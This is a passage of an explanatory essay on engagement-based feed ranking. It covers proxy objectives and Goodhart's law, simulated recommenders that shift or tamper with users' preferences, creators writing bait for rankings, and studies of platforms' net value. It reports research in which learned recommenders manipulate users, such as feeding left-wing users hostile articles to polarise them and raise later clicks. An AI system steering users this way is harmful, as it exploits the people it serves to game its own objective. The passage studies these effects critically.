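The audit fits the theory but doesn't show that haste is the cause, because the two Facebook systems differ in many ways besides how quickly people choose. Users may also have hidden their prejudices when rating posts. The researchers reply that this should have affected both systems equally, but for suggested friends they asked how familiar each person was, which gave users less to hide. The laboratory result from the first experiment is still the most direct evidence that haste matters.

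### What an incomplete objective leaves out

A company could interpret every click correctly and still neglect something that its formula doesn't measure. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about when this kind of failure is certain.

In this model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a system has a fixed objective that includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs. The system keeps raising its score on the objective until it can raise it no further. The argument depends mainly on two more conditions. Pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute left out of the objective must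 be able to fall low enough to do serious damage.

Under those conditions, the person eventually ends up worse off than at the start. If the omitted attribute can fall far enough, the system will push the person's well-being down to any given level or below it. This happens whichever attributes the objective includes, as long as it omits one, and whatever method the system uses to optimise. Once all the resources are in use, the system can raise what it measures only by taking from what it doesn't. Those trades may help at first, but each further gain matters less to the person and each further loss matters more. The system keeps making them because its objective counts only the gains.

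Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a feed whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. To represent limited attention and screen space, the squares of the four scores can add up to no more than 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the feed starts with invented scores of 1 on each of those and 7 on each of the others, a total of 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement quality, the total rises to 20, with all four scores at 5. But the objective can still increase, so the system continues until revenue and engagement quality reach about 7.1 and the other two scores fall to zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

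Real feeds meet some of the theorem's conditions. No company measures everything its users care about, and each post in the feed takes a place another could have had. But companies change their objectives, as X did when it cut the weight on replies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular changes can avoid the bad outcome. The person must keep redirecting the system towards whatever matters most at that moment, and the system must move slowly and waste nothing. A company that adjusts its weights to improve retention doesn't meet the first requirement, because it is using one proxy to correct another.

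Platforms also can't optimise a real feed's objective without limit, because there are only so many posts to choose from and unhappy users leave. Stopping early would have helped in the example, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the theorem among works that discuss limiting optimisation as a safeguard. But the theorem doesn't establish how soon the decline begins. A feed today might be rising from 16 to 20, where more optimisation still does good, or falling towards 14.1. Finding out which requires measuring what the objective leaves out.

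An objective can also go wrong by rewarding something that is useful only as a means. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the real goal earns a large reward, then little for a long time. Waiting at an intermediate step earns a small reward every time, so a system that maximises its average reward waits there forever. Return visits to an app might be such an intermediate step. They matter to the user because there may be something worth reading, but a feed rewarded for each return could do well by giving people reasons to check the app and little worth reading when they do.

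### Systems that change their users

In all of these models, the user's wants stay the same while the ranking misreads or neglects them. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider the possibility, raised by Russell, that an algorithm could do better by changing its users. They point out that its predictions can improve because users' interests change or because people with less predictable tastes leave.

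The researchers built a toy news service in which seeing an article about a topic always made a user more interested in that topic, and users became more loyal when the top article suited them. Users' interests were therefore certain to drift, and the researchers wanted to know whether the training method affected that drift. They compared ordinary training with a method that runs twenty recommenders in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best. The second method produced accurate predictions sooner, but it made users' interests drift faster and further. In the end, a single type of user typically came to dominate the service.

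This matters for feeds because companies also select among versions of their algorithms. If a company tests versions for several weeks and keeps whichever brings people back most often, it may pick one that works by changing them, even with a formula like Twitter's, which gave no direct credit for changing readers. This could happen without anyone at the company intending or noticing it.

A recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period has a more direct incentive to change users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared such a system with one that maximised only immediate engagement. The simulated users drifted towards preferences that suited what they expected the recommender to offer. Users with certain preferences also chose more predictably, so a recommender could gain by steering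 people towards those preferences. The table shows how much users valued the items they chose, first by their preferences at the time and then by their initial preferences.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

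The long-term system got the most engagement, but what its users chose had slightly negative value by the standards they began with. Adding the penalty reduced engagement somewhat and largely prevented the shift.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a test for this behaviour. A recommender exploits "user tampering" if it makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. In their simulation, a system chose thirty political articles for each user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the time finding out their leanings. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. This made them more partisan, and so more likely to click on the left-wing articles it showed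 them later. The system learned to tamper with every type of user except centrists.

Both simulations show that a system can discover such strategies without anyone programming them in, but they don't show that real feeds use them. Kasirzadeh and Evans built in the rule that opposing views polarise people, citing studies of social media users, and Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that the long-term system would act on its incentive. Carroll and colleagues also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much such unwanted influence occurs in practice. X users keep following accounts that the feed led them to, so a feed's effects can last, but that alone doesn't show that anyone's underlying preferences changed.

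If users' preferences do change, it is harder to say which preferences a ranking should be judged by. Judging it by what users want afterwards would excuse any successful manipulation, since they may be content with the result. But if the standard is what they wanted at the start, every change counts as damage, even for Ellie House, who realised through her Netflix recommendations that she was bisexual. Kasirzadeh and Evans add that a system tied to old preferences would serve people badly if they became interested in politics of their own accord.

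Carroll and colleagues suggest comparing the changes with those that would have happened under random recommendations, as a rough substitute for having no recommender at all. That helps isolate the algorithm's influence, but not all influence is bad, and a random feed also shapes the people who read it. A better question is whether people would endorse the change if they knew how it had come about. House might well say yes, but someone who learned that a system had fed them hostile articles to make them click more would probably say no. This keeps reflective preference as the standard but makes it harder to apply, because people reflect using the preferences the feed has given them.

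### Creators who write for the ranking

Most of these models also take the supply of posts as given, but the people who write posts learn too. Under Twitter's 2023 weights, the instructions for claiming a train refund scored 0.275 and the insult to commuters scored 0.850. Suppose the author of the instructions adds that anyone who doesn't bother to claim deserves to be ripped off, and this raises the chance of a reply from 1% to 5%. The post now scores 0.815. It contains the same advice but reaches far more people and starts more arguments. The author can learn to write this way without seeing the formula, by noticing which posts do well.

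If enough authors do this, replies become a sign that an author knows how to provoke people, even if they may have been a fair sign of an interesting post when the company chose the weight. This is a familiar example of Goodhart's law. Clickbait developed in much the same way. Mick found labels in X's code for posts written to bait people into replying, which suggests that X sees a similar problem with replies.

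Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan do not model how creators respond to a ranking, although they note that new types of content appear every day. Including that response would make it easier for the gap between engagement and value to widen. A company that picks from existing posts can make its feed only as moreish as the most moreish posts it has, but creators competing for places in the feed will make even more moreish ones. This competition could also do good. If a ranking rewarded posts that readers were still glad they had read the next day, people who write clear refund instructions would have a reason to write more of them.

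Creators' behaviour also limits what experiments on ranking can show. If a company tries new weights on 1% of its users, creators still get nearly all of their readers through the old ranking and have little reason to write differently. The test therefore measures how the new ranking handles posts written for the old one, and may miss much of the benefit or harm that would appear once the company gave the new ranking to everyone.

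The incentive to publish sensational material predates engagement-based ranking. Newspapers ran sensational headlines long before feeds existed, and an outrageous post can spread in a chronological feed because people share it. Ranking by engagement strengthens the incentive by also showing the post to people whose friends never shared it.

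## Why is a fault in the ranking a separate question from whether the platform does good?

A platform's users could be much better off with it than without it, even if its ranking treats impulse as interest, neglects whatever its formula leaves out and encourages people to post bait. Similarly, a village might have one bus a day, which makes a twenty-minute detour past a shopping centre because the shopping centre pays the bus company. The villagers are better off with the bus than without it, so the detour is no reason to scrap the service, but the benefit doesn't excuse the detour.

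### Net value and ranking shortfall

Let V0 be how well off people would be without the platform, V1 how well off they are with the platform as it is, and V2 how well off they would be if the same platform used the best feasible ranking. The symbols are not standard in the literature and serve here only to make the argument exact. They give two differences:

net value of the platform = V1 − V0

ranking shortfall = V2 − V1

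"Without the platform" means people do whatever they would do instead, such as calling a friend, watching television or opening a rival app. "The same platform" means the accounts, features and rules on permitted posts stay as they are, and only the choice and order of posts change. "Feasible" means the company could build the ranking and keep the service running with it.

Unlike net value, the shortfall can't be negative, because the present ranking is itself feasible and the best feasible ranking can't be worse than it. Nearly every platform will have some shortfall, so it is more useful to ask how large it is than whether it exists.

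Misalignment is the part of a ranking's shortfall that would remain even if every forecast were right, because the company set the system the wrong objective, as when the insult to commuters outranked the refund instructions. A ranking may also fall short through an ordinary technical weakness, bad forecasting, such as predicting that a keen gardener will ignore a post about roses.

### Four platforms

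We can't work out a platform's shortfall from its net value alone. The four platforms below and their scores are invented. On the scale used, life without the platform scores 100.

| Platform | V0 | V1 | V2 | Net value | Ranking shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support network for parents of ill children | 100 | 120 | 150 | +20 | 30 |
| Site for sharing knitting patterns | 100 | 120 | 122 | +20 | 2 |
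| Neighbourhood news app | 100 | 90 | 120 | −10 | 30 |
| App for rating classmates' looks | 100 | 90 | 92 | −10 | 2 |

Parents use the support network to find other families with the same rare illness, whom they would otherwise never meet. But its feed ranks furious arguments about miracle cures above answers to their questions. Closing the network would leave each parent 20 points worse off, while a better ranking would leave each of them 30 points better off.

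The knitting site does as much good as the support network, and its ranking needs little attention. Its posts are all about equally valuable, and none are very hard to stop looking at. Under these conditions, the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues implies that maximising engagement is nearly best for users. Even then, a small loss of value on each post adds up over a long visit.

People post about burst pipes and road closures on the neighbourhood app, but its ranking gives more prominence to accusations against neighbours. Residents would be better off without the app as it stands, but with a better ranking they would be 20 points better off than without it. A council that knew only that the app was harmful might ban it, and residents would miss out on that benefit.

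A better ranking would barely improve the app for rating classmates, because the harm comes from the ratings and not from their order. Its users would still be worse off with the app (92) than without it (100), so they need a different app or none.

Some people think real social media is closer to this last case. *Maybe social media can't be fixed* (mdmakowsky, 2026) lists ways to redesign a platform, such as requiring users to register with a school or employer's email address and keeping strangers out of conversations. The blogger doubts these would work, because users want anonymity and want to gang up on people, and concludes that the problem is "the customer". If so, a new ranking can't do much. But the post offers no measurements, and ranking affects how many strangers see a target's posts, which partly determines the size of the mob.

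Neither a platform's net value nor its shortfall can be worked out from the other, but changing the ranking can affect both. If the neighbourhood app adopted the best feasible ranking, its net value would rise from −10 to +20 and its shortfall would fall to zero.

### What popularity and complaints are evidence of

Billions of people choose to use social media, as its defenders often point out. They are choosing between the platform as it is and life without it, so their choice is evidence about its net value. No company has offered them the same platform with the best feasible ranking, so their choice doesn't show whether the ranking could be better. Similarly, a full dining room in a town with one restaurant shows that people would rather eat there than cook, but not that the food is as good as the kitchen could make it. Popularity is imperfect evidence even of net value, since some people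 stay only because their friends do, and economists have tried to measure that value more directly.

A user who says "the feed serves me rubbish" is comparing the posts they got with others they might have got. The complaint is evidence that the ranking fell short, provided that better posts existed and a ranking could have found them. A parent on a support network that does good and a resident on a neighbourhood app that does harm could be equally justified in making this complaint, so it alone isn't enough to decide whether either should leave.

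Evidence about V1 alone is harder to interpret, because V1 appears in both differences. Suppose a survey finds that a platform's users are unhappier than anyone thought. Net value is then probably lower too, and the shortfall is higher if a better ranking would have made them happier. But the users may have been unhappy before they joined, or might be just as unhappy with any ranking. Researchers need to compare them with people who are off the platform to estimate net value, and with people who use it under another ranking to estimate the shortfall.

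### Statements that keep the questions apart, and statements that merge them

Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook and Instagram's owner, Meta, testified in February 2026 at a Los Angeles trial over whether the company's platforms deliberately addict and harm children. He said Meta had once set goals for how much time users spent on its platforms but had moved away from them to focus on usefulness. *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids' Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes him defending a "basic assumption" that "if something is valuable, people will use it more". *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (Daily Journal) reports that he called time spent a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable. Jurors saw internal projections in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user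 in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026.

Zuckerberg's assumption gives some support to the claim that a platform has net value, because people seldom keep returning to something that gives them nothing. It is a much weaker defence of how a company tunes its feed because, as in Kleinberg's model, six extra minutes could come from better posts or from posts that are harder to stop watching. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, made a similar point when he asked whether people tend to use something more if it is addictive. Zuckerberg replied that he wasn't sure what to say to that and didn't think it applied.

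A federal judge, James Boasberg, merged the questions in another way when he ruled for Meta in a competition case brought by the Federal Trade Commission. He wrote that Meta wants users to spend as much time as possible on its apps and tunes its algorithms to show them "the content they most want to see". If the posts that hold people longest are by definition the ones they most want, the feed can fall short only by predicting badly which posts will hold them. Ezra Klein objected to Boasberg's sentence in his New York Times column *To beat the algorithm, you need to start paying attention*. "The algorithms serve the company's ends, not my ends," he wrote, adding that Meta could ask him what he wanted to see. His objection is about the gap between what the feed shows him and what he wants to see, and someone who thinks Instagram does a great deal of good could share it.

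Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who gave internal company documents to the US authorities, kept the two questions apart when she addressed a Senate subcommittee in October 2021. In her spoken statement, transcribed by CNN (2021), she said the company wanted people to believe that they couldn't share photographs of their children with old friends without being "inundated with anger driven virality", and she denied that this was so. In *Statement of Frances Haugen*, Haugen (2021) also wrote that Facebook has the potential "to bring out the best in us". She was claiming that the shortfall is large, which didn't require her to claim that people would be better off without Facebook. The harms she listed in the same statement, including harms to children and democracy, don't by themselves establish the shortfall or the platform's net value. Establishing net value requires weighing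 the harms against the benefits, and establishing the shortfall requires showing that another ranking would avoid them.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms: A Discussion Guide* invites readers to work out which benefits of social media come from "simply connecting people online", which from recommendation algorithms, and which specifically from optimising for engagement. The support network's feed didn't help a parent who found another family through the search box. A recommendation algorithm did help a parent who found one through a recommended post, though perhaps a different algorithm would have recommended the post sooner.

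When OpenAI launched its video app Sora in 2025, Sam Altman's blog listed "Optimize for long-term user satisfaction" as a principle for the app. To meet it, most users looking back over six months should feel that their lives were better than if they hadn't used Sora. This is a test of the app's net value, not of how well its feed is ranked. An app that made most of its users one point better off would pass, even if another ranking would have made them thirty points better off. It would also pass if it badly harmed a large minority. OpenAI ended the app about six months later. The blogger Reece (2026) attributed this to the app being a distraction and too expensive to run, neither of which shows whether Sora would have passed.

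### The comparison with a chronological feed

A third comparison, between a feed with ranking and one without it, often replaces both. In September 2026, after the Australian government announced a plan that could return users to chronological feeds, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, told reporters there that without ranking algorithms the app would be far less engaging and interesting, and that creators would find it harder to reach an audience (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*). Haugen had predicted this defence five years earlier. She told senators, in another exchange that CNN transcribed, that Facebook would say people wouldn't like it as much without engagement-based ranking.

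Mosseri may well be right. Suppose that parents on the support network score 120 with engagement-based ranking, and would score 112 with a chronological feed and 150 with the best feasible ranking. Mosseri's argument, if it succeeds, establishes the 8-point gain over the chronological feed, but it has no bearing on the 30-point shortfall from the best feasible ranking.

Some evidence supports the 8. Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) cites Instagram's figure that by 2016, before it began ranking, users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds. Narayanan also describes looking for new restaurants in Princeton, a town too small to support an account devoted to its food. TikTok can show him the occasional Princeton video from accounts that mostly post about other things. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users had a small overall preference for the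 tweets that engagement-based ranking chose.

Narayanan nevertheless thinks that people who call for a return to chronological feeds confuse recommendation in general with engagement optimisation, which is one kind of recommendation. *Better Feeds*, a report by the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), similarly describes today's default feeds versus chronological ones as "a false choice".

A chronological feed can still help measure a shortfall, because it is a feasible ranking that a company could build. If users are 5 points better off with it than with the present feed, the shortfall is at least 5. If they are worse off, the shortfall could still be any size. The same reasoning applies to every alternative that someone tests.

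Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes one such success, an experiment on the social network Bluesky around the 2024 US election. The researchers built an engagement-based feed and a redesigned one that reduced the influence of extreme and very prolific posters. After the election, people with the redesigned feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based one. The engagement-based feed therefore fell short on enjoyment for those users. But enjoyment is only one part of well-being, and the researchers' engagement-based feed was an imitation of the ones large companies use.

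### Losses to people who are not users

The scores so far cover only users, but something that benefits users may harm other people. Haugen argues in her written statement that people who don't use Facebook suffer when its users become radicalised. Narayanan points out that people who consume election misinformation "may actually love it".

Imagine a platform where people mock strangers, with as many people outside it as on it. Users score 120 and outsiders 95, for a total of 215. The ranking users would like best shows them more mockery, which raises their score to 130 and lowers the outsiders' score to 80. The total falls to 210, so the best ranking for users is worse for the two groups combined.

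The objection shows that "best" has no meaning until someone says whose welfare counts. The distinction still holds, because net value and shortfall can each be calculated for users alone and again for everyone. But V0, V1 and V2 must all be calculated for the same group. Otherwise, a company can defend its platform by citing its users' pleasure while a critic attacks the ranking for its effects on an election, and the two will seem to disagree when both may be right.

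### Stretching the word "feasible"

If V2 stands for the best ranking anyone can imagine, such as one that reads minds, every platform falls far short and the accusation of misalignment means nothing. Nobody knows the true V2 for a real platform. In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, even Edelson, who argues that social media needs to be better, concedes that "we don't yet know exactly how to make social media safer".

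A company can instead define "feasible" too narrowly. If it counts a ranking as feasible only when the ranking keeps engagement at its present level, it rules out most alternatives before anyone tests them, and its own feed will appear to have almost no shortfall.

Critics can answer this objection by naming an alternative ranking. Someone can test whether a feed is worse for users than the one the Bluesky researchers built, but not whether it is "far from ideal". KGI suggests running such tests over a long period by exempting some users from ranking changes for at least twelve months and publishing the results. Comparing a feed with a named ranking shows only the minimum by which it falls short, but that is enough to show a fault. The objection therefore applies only to accusations that name no alternative, and a fault in the ranking is still a separate question from the platform's overall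 value.

### Who pays for the service

A better ranking might also bring in less money. ProMarket's *How FTC v Meta Reshapes the Debate on Social Media* (2026) quotes Boasberg's finding that time spent is "the best proxy for what drives these apps' revenue: ads". BusinessLIVE's *The only way to fix Facebook is doing so together, not alone* (2021) reports that Haugen accepted that the changes she wanted would probably mean less engagement, advertising and profit. If revenue from the engagement-ranked feed pays for the servers, replacing that feed could shrink the service that people value.

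This is a serious objection, but a platform's profit can fall without its service shrinking. Suppose the support network earns $10 a year from each user and spends $6 per user to run. A ranking that reduced revenue to $8 would halve the profit, but the parents could carry on as before. A ranking that reduced it to $5 would force the company to charge users, cut features or close. The best feasible ranking is therefore the best one that still covers the $6. If that ranking takes parents to 140 rather than 150, the shortfall is 20 rather than 30.

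The objection makes the shortfall smaller and harder to estimate, since outsiders seldom know how much money each ranking would bring in. In the extreme case, no better ranking would cover the costs, so the shortfall would be close to zero. The feed would then be about as good as advertising can pay for, and critics would have to object to the business model instead.

Theory gives some reason to doubt that the conflict is always so sharp. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a platform that can't measure what users get out of the popular and niche items it recommends. Maximising engagement can leave those users much worse off, however much the platform cares about the future. A simple rule that recommends a more varied mix serves them much better. As the platform gives more weight to the future, this rule comes close to both the best possible result for users and the highest possible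 engagement. Real companies may be less patient than the platform in the model.

A drop in engagement also does not show that users have lost anything. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reports the companies' standard reply that people claim to prefer a feed without algorithms but engage less when they get one. He then asks whether less engagement is bad. It is bad for advertising revenue, but users may have avoided spending some time they would have regretted.

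### What other people post

Creators learn to write for the ranking. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. It is therefore unclear what "the same platform with a better ranking" would contain.

Suppose the support network moves a few hundred parents to the best feasible ranking. They rise from 120 to 128, because the new ranking picks better posts from the existing supply. If the company moves everyone, people who post have a reason to answer questions instead of starting arguments, and parents eventually reach 150. The experiment on a few hundred parents would have revealed less than a third of the shortfall. An experiment like this could also overstate the shortfall, if people later learned to write bait for the new ranking and undid some of the early gain.

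*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) uses a mathematical model to study how creators respond to a ranking. If users are all alike and get some baseline benefit from what they view, engagement-based ranking leaves them worse off than random recommendations, once creators have adapted to each system. With two types of user, either system can be better for users. So the effect on creators can be large enough to reverse a judgement about a ranking, but the model doesn't show how often that happens on real platforms.

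Even a very long experiment would miss some effects. Narayanan notes that if a ranking damages a country's democracy, it harms everyone there, including the people whose feeds the company left alone. The two groups then look the same, so the ranking appears to have done no harm. Measuring the platform's net value poses a similar problem, because someone who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay, which wouldn't happen if the platform had never existed.

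In principle, we can solve this by defining V0, V1 and V2 for the whole population, after people have had time to adapt. Both differences then keep their meaning. But they are much harder to measure, and tests on a few users are not a reliable way to measure them.

### When the ranking is the product

On some apps, removing the ranking would leave almost nothing, so judging it separately from the app may seem pointless. Narayanan calls TikTok an "almost purely algorithm-driven platform", and Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, writes that on such apps "the algorithm is everything". Older platforms have moved the same way. According to ProMarket, Boasberg found the most-used part of Meta's apps "indistinguishable from the offerings on TikTok and YouTube". Tech Policy Press' *Key Excerpts Meta Wins Bout with FTC Over Instagram WhatsApp Deals* also quotes him as writing that Facebook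 and Instagram "bear little resemblance" to what readers might remember from the 2010s.

A ranking's shortfall is measured against another possible ranking, not against having no ranking. A music radio station is little more than its choice of songs, yet its listeners may prefer it to silence and still be right that it plays the same ten records too often. Similarly, people may be better off with TikTok than without it, and better off still if it chose their videos differently.

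The two questions are partly connected if such an app turns out to be harmful. Suppose it shows only recommended videos, and its users score 90 when they would score 100 without it. The company could presumably choose videos that did people no harm, or show ten good ones and then stop. If a ranking like that would bring users back to 100 and still bring in enough money to run the service, the shortfall must be at least 10. In general, if some feasible ranking would leave people no worse off than they would be without the platform, the shortfall is at least as large as the harm.

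This condition fails for the app for rating classmates, because the harm comes from a feature that no ranking can remove. It would also fail for a video app that could survive only by keeping people watching longer than is good for them. Where the condition holds, proof that an app harms its users also proves that its ranking has a fault. But an app with a poor ranking may still do good, so evidence of one doesn't rule out the other.

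## What do studies of a platform's total value measure?

Facebook is free to use, so its price doesn't show what it is worth to its users. To estimate a platform's net value (V1 − V0), economists have asked people how much money they would want to give it up, paid people to leave it and measured how they felt, and studied students' mental health as Facebook reached one college after another. The results range from large benefits to modest harm, partly because "without the platform" means different things in different studies.

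### The price of giving up a service

Gross domestic product (GDP) largely overlooks free services because it counts what people pay for. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni, in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, proposed measuring the value of such services directly. Participants choose whether to keep a service or give it up for a set period in return for money. Some of the choices have real consequences, so people have a reason to answer honestly. Someone who would give up Facebook for a month for $60 but not for $40 values that month of access at between $40 and $60. The economists concluded that digital goods had brought large gains in well-being that GDP misses.

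Willingness to accept, the smallest sum a person would take to give something up, can be very different from what the same person would pay for it. In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, Sunstein (2026) describes a survey of 828 Americans. He asked some what they would pay to use Facebook and others what they would want to be paid to stop. Among Facebook users, the median answers were $5 a month to use it and $99 a month to stop. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but the ratio in many experiments is about two to one, compared with about twenty to one in this survey.

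Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, distrusts both figures. The $5 may reflect a protest against being charged for something that has always been free. The $99 may be too high, because people who name a price for giving something up tend not to think about what else the money could buy. He also suggests that some people would pay little to keep using social media because they consider it a waste of time.

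Like a platform's popularity, either figure is evidence about the whole service, so it doesn't show whether the feed could be better. A woman who leaves Facebook loses the birthday reminders, the school parents' group and the second-hand furniture listings along with the feed. The payment she would want for leaving could rise when the feed gets worse, because a feed that is hard to stop scrolling may also be hard to give up.

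### Paying people to leave

Researchers can also pay people to leave a platform and see how their lives change. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, did this with Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. According to Sunstein, they recruited 2,743 users through Facebook ads, and the median user wanted $100 to deactivate their account for the month. The researchers then took the 61% who would accept less than $102, paid a random half to leave, and kept the other half on Facebook for comparison.

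The people who left Facebook spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. They were also happier, more satisfied with their lives, less anxious and less depressed. These improvements were about 25–40% as large as what people typically gain from therapy. They used Facebook less after the experiment, yet the median person still wanted to be paid about $86 to stay away for another month.

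Sunstein offers several explanations for why people demanded $86 to spend another month off Facebook, even though the first went better than usual. They may have started from their first answer and adjusted it too little. They may not have noticed a small improvement, or not have connected it with leaving Facebook. They may not want to be the only one of their friends who is absent. Or they may get things from Facebook that matter to them without making them happier, such as political knowledge or family news.

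If the last explanation is right, we can't judge a platform's net value by mood alone. Someone might reasonably accept feeling slightly worse to keep in touch with a sick cousin. But the other explanations suggest that $86 overstates what Facebook is worth, and the experiment can't distinguish among the explanations.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment from the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the vote. They paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks, so that everyone had to deactivate.

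They measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, the longer break improved scores by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the improvement is equivalent to about 4% of people moving up one step on a five-step scale, such as from being happy "sometimes" to "often". By comparison, psychological treatments such as mindfulness improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations.

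The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested. Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram, at 0.111, but the researchers had not planned that analysis. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the same experiment, leaving had little or no effect on people's political views or opinions of opposing parties.

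In the 2020 study, the researchers accepted only people who would leave the platform for $25 a week, the same rate the median user asked for in the 2018 study ($100 for four weeks). Both experiments therefore left out the people who put the highest price on the platform. Fewer than 1% of the users Meta invited to the 2020 study completed it. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, though the independent academics had the final say on the analysis and the text.

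The 2020 study also tracked app use on some participants' phones. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram moved essentially all of the 20 minutes they saved to other apps. So V0 in this study is mostly life with a different set of apps, including TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat.

The results are hard to connect to ranking because deactivation removes friends' photographs, arguments, advertisements and ranking together, and the small improvement in mood could come from losing any of them. The experiment could also miss harm from engagement-based ranking. If such ranking does similar damage on every app, someone who swaps Instagram for TikTok is no better off, and people who deactivated will look like those who didn't.

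### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

When a person deactivates their account, their friends usually stay on the platform. Facebook's early growth allows a comparison between whole colleges, because the company opened the site to one college after another in 2004 and 2005. Researchers can compare the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change at colleges that didn't have it yet. The difference is an estimate of Facebook's effect if nothing else affecting mental health followed the same timetable.

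Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this method in a 2022 study. They estimated that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, as reported by Allcott and colleagues. That is about 40% larger than the improvement from leaving Facebook in 2020. One possible reason is that a whole college got Facebook at about the same time, so the estimate can include effects on students who didn't join.

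Facebook had no news feed in those years, so feed ranking can't have caused the harm. This is some of the clearest evidence that a platform can make people worse off for reasons unrelated to how it orders posts. It doesn't show whether the later ranked feed added to the harm or reduced it. It also doesn't measure the net value of today's Facebook, which has over a hundred times as many users and works very differently.

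### TikTok and Instagram as traps

Sunstein compares social media to a party on Saturday night. You would rather go than be the only one of your friends to stay home, but you would be happiest if the host cancelled it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether students feel this way about TikTok and Instagram.

Their argument depends on separating two kinds of absence. Let *u*(1, *X*) be a student's well-being when the student uses TikTok and a share *X* of other people do too. Let *u*(0, *X*) be the same student's well-being when they stay off it while the others carry on, and *u*(0, 0) their well-being when nobody uses it. TikTok then has two values for this student:

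value of using it = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*)

value of its existing = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, 0)

Suppose the student scores 90 when using TikTok along with everyone else, 70 when only they are off it, and 100 when nobody has it. Using TikTok is worth 20 points to the student when everyone else uses it, but they would be 10 points better off if nobody had it. They would therefore want money to quit alone and would pay for everyone to quit, and these answers are consistent. Addiction and weak self-control can make matters worse, but the trap doesn't depend on them. V1 is 90 in both cases, while V0 is 70 if the student quits alone and 100 if everyone quits. Studies that pay people to quit one at a time use 70 as V0.

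The experiment took place in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. Participants first gave the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate their own account for four weeks. The researchers would later draw a random offer for some of them, and a student whose minimum was no higher than the offer would deactivate their account and be paid. Students had no reason to overstate their minimum, because doing so couldn't raise the offer and might make them miss one they would have accepted.

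Bursztyn and colleagues then asked students for the same figure, assuming that every other participant at their university had also been offered money to leave. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or would need to be paid, for all the participants, including themselves, to deactivate. They told students that this would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up. They also asked the same questions of users of navigation apps, or "Maps", which people have less reason to use just because others do.

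The table gives average values for current users. A minus sign means that people would pay to be rid of the app.

| Value of four weeks of the app | TikTok | Instagram | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own access, others stay | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Own access, others also asked to leave | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| Access for all participants, including oneself | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |
| Median answer to the last question | −$10 | $10 | $30 |

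The fall from the first row to the second shows that the apps are less useful when fewer friends are on them. In the third row, the average becomes negative for both social platforms. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave, as would 83% of non-users for TikTok and 56% for Instagram.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) found that users who wished the platform did not exist most often said they stayed because they feared missing out. Among these users, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave this as their main reason.

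### Objections to the trap experiment

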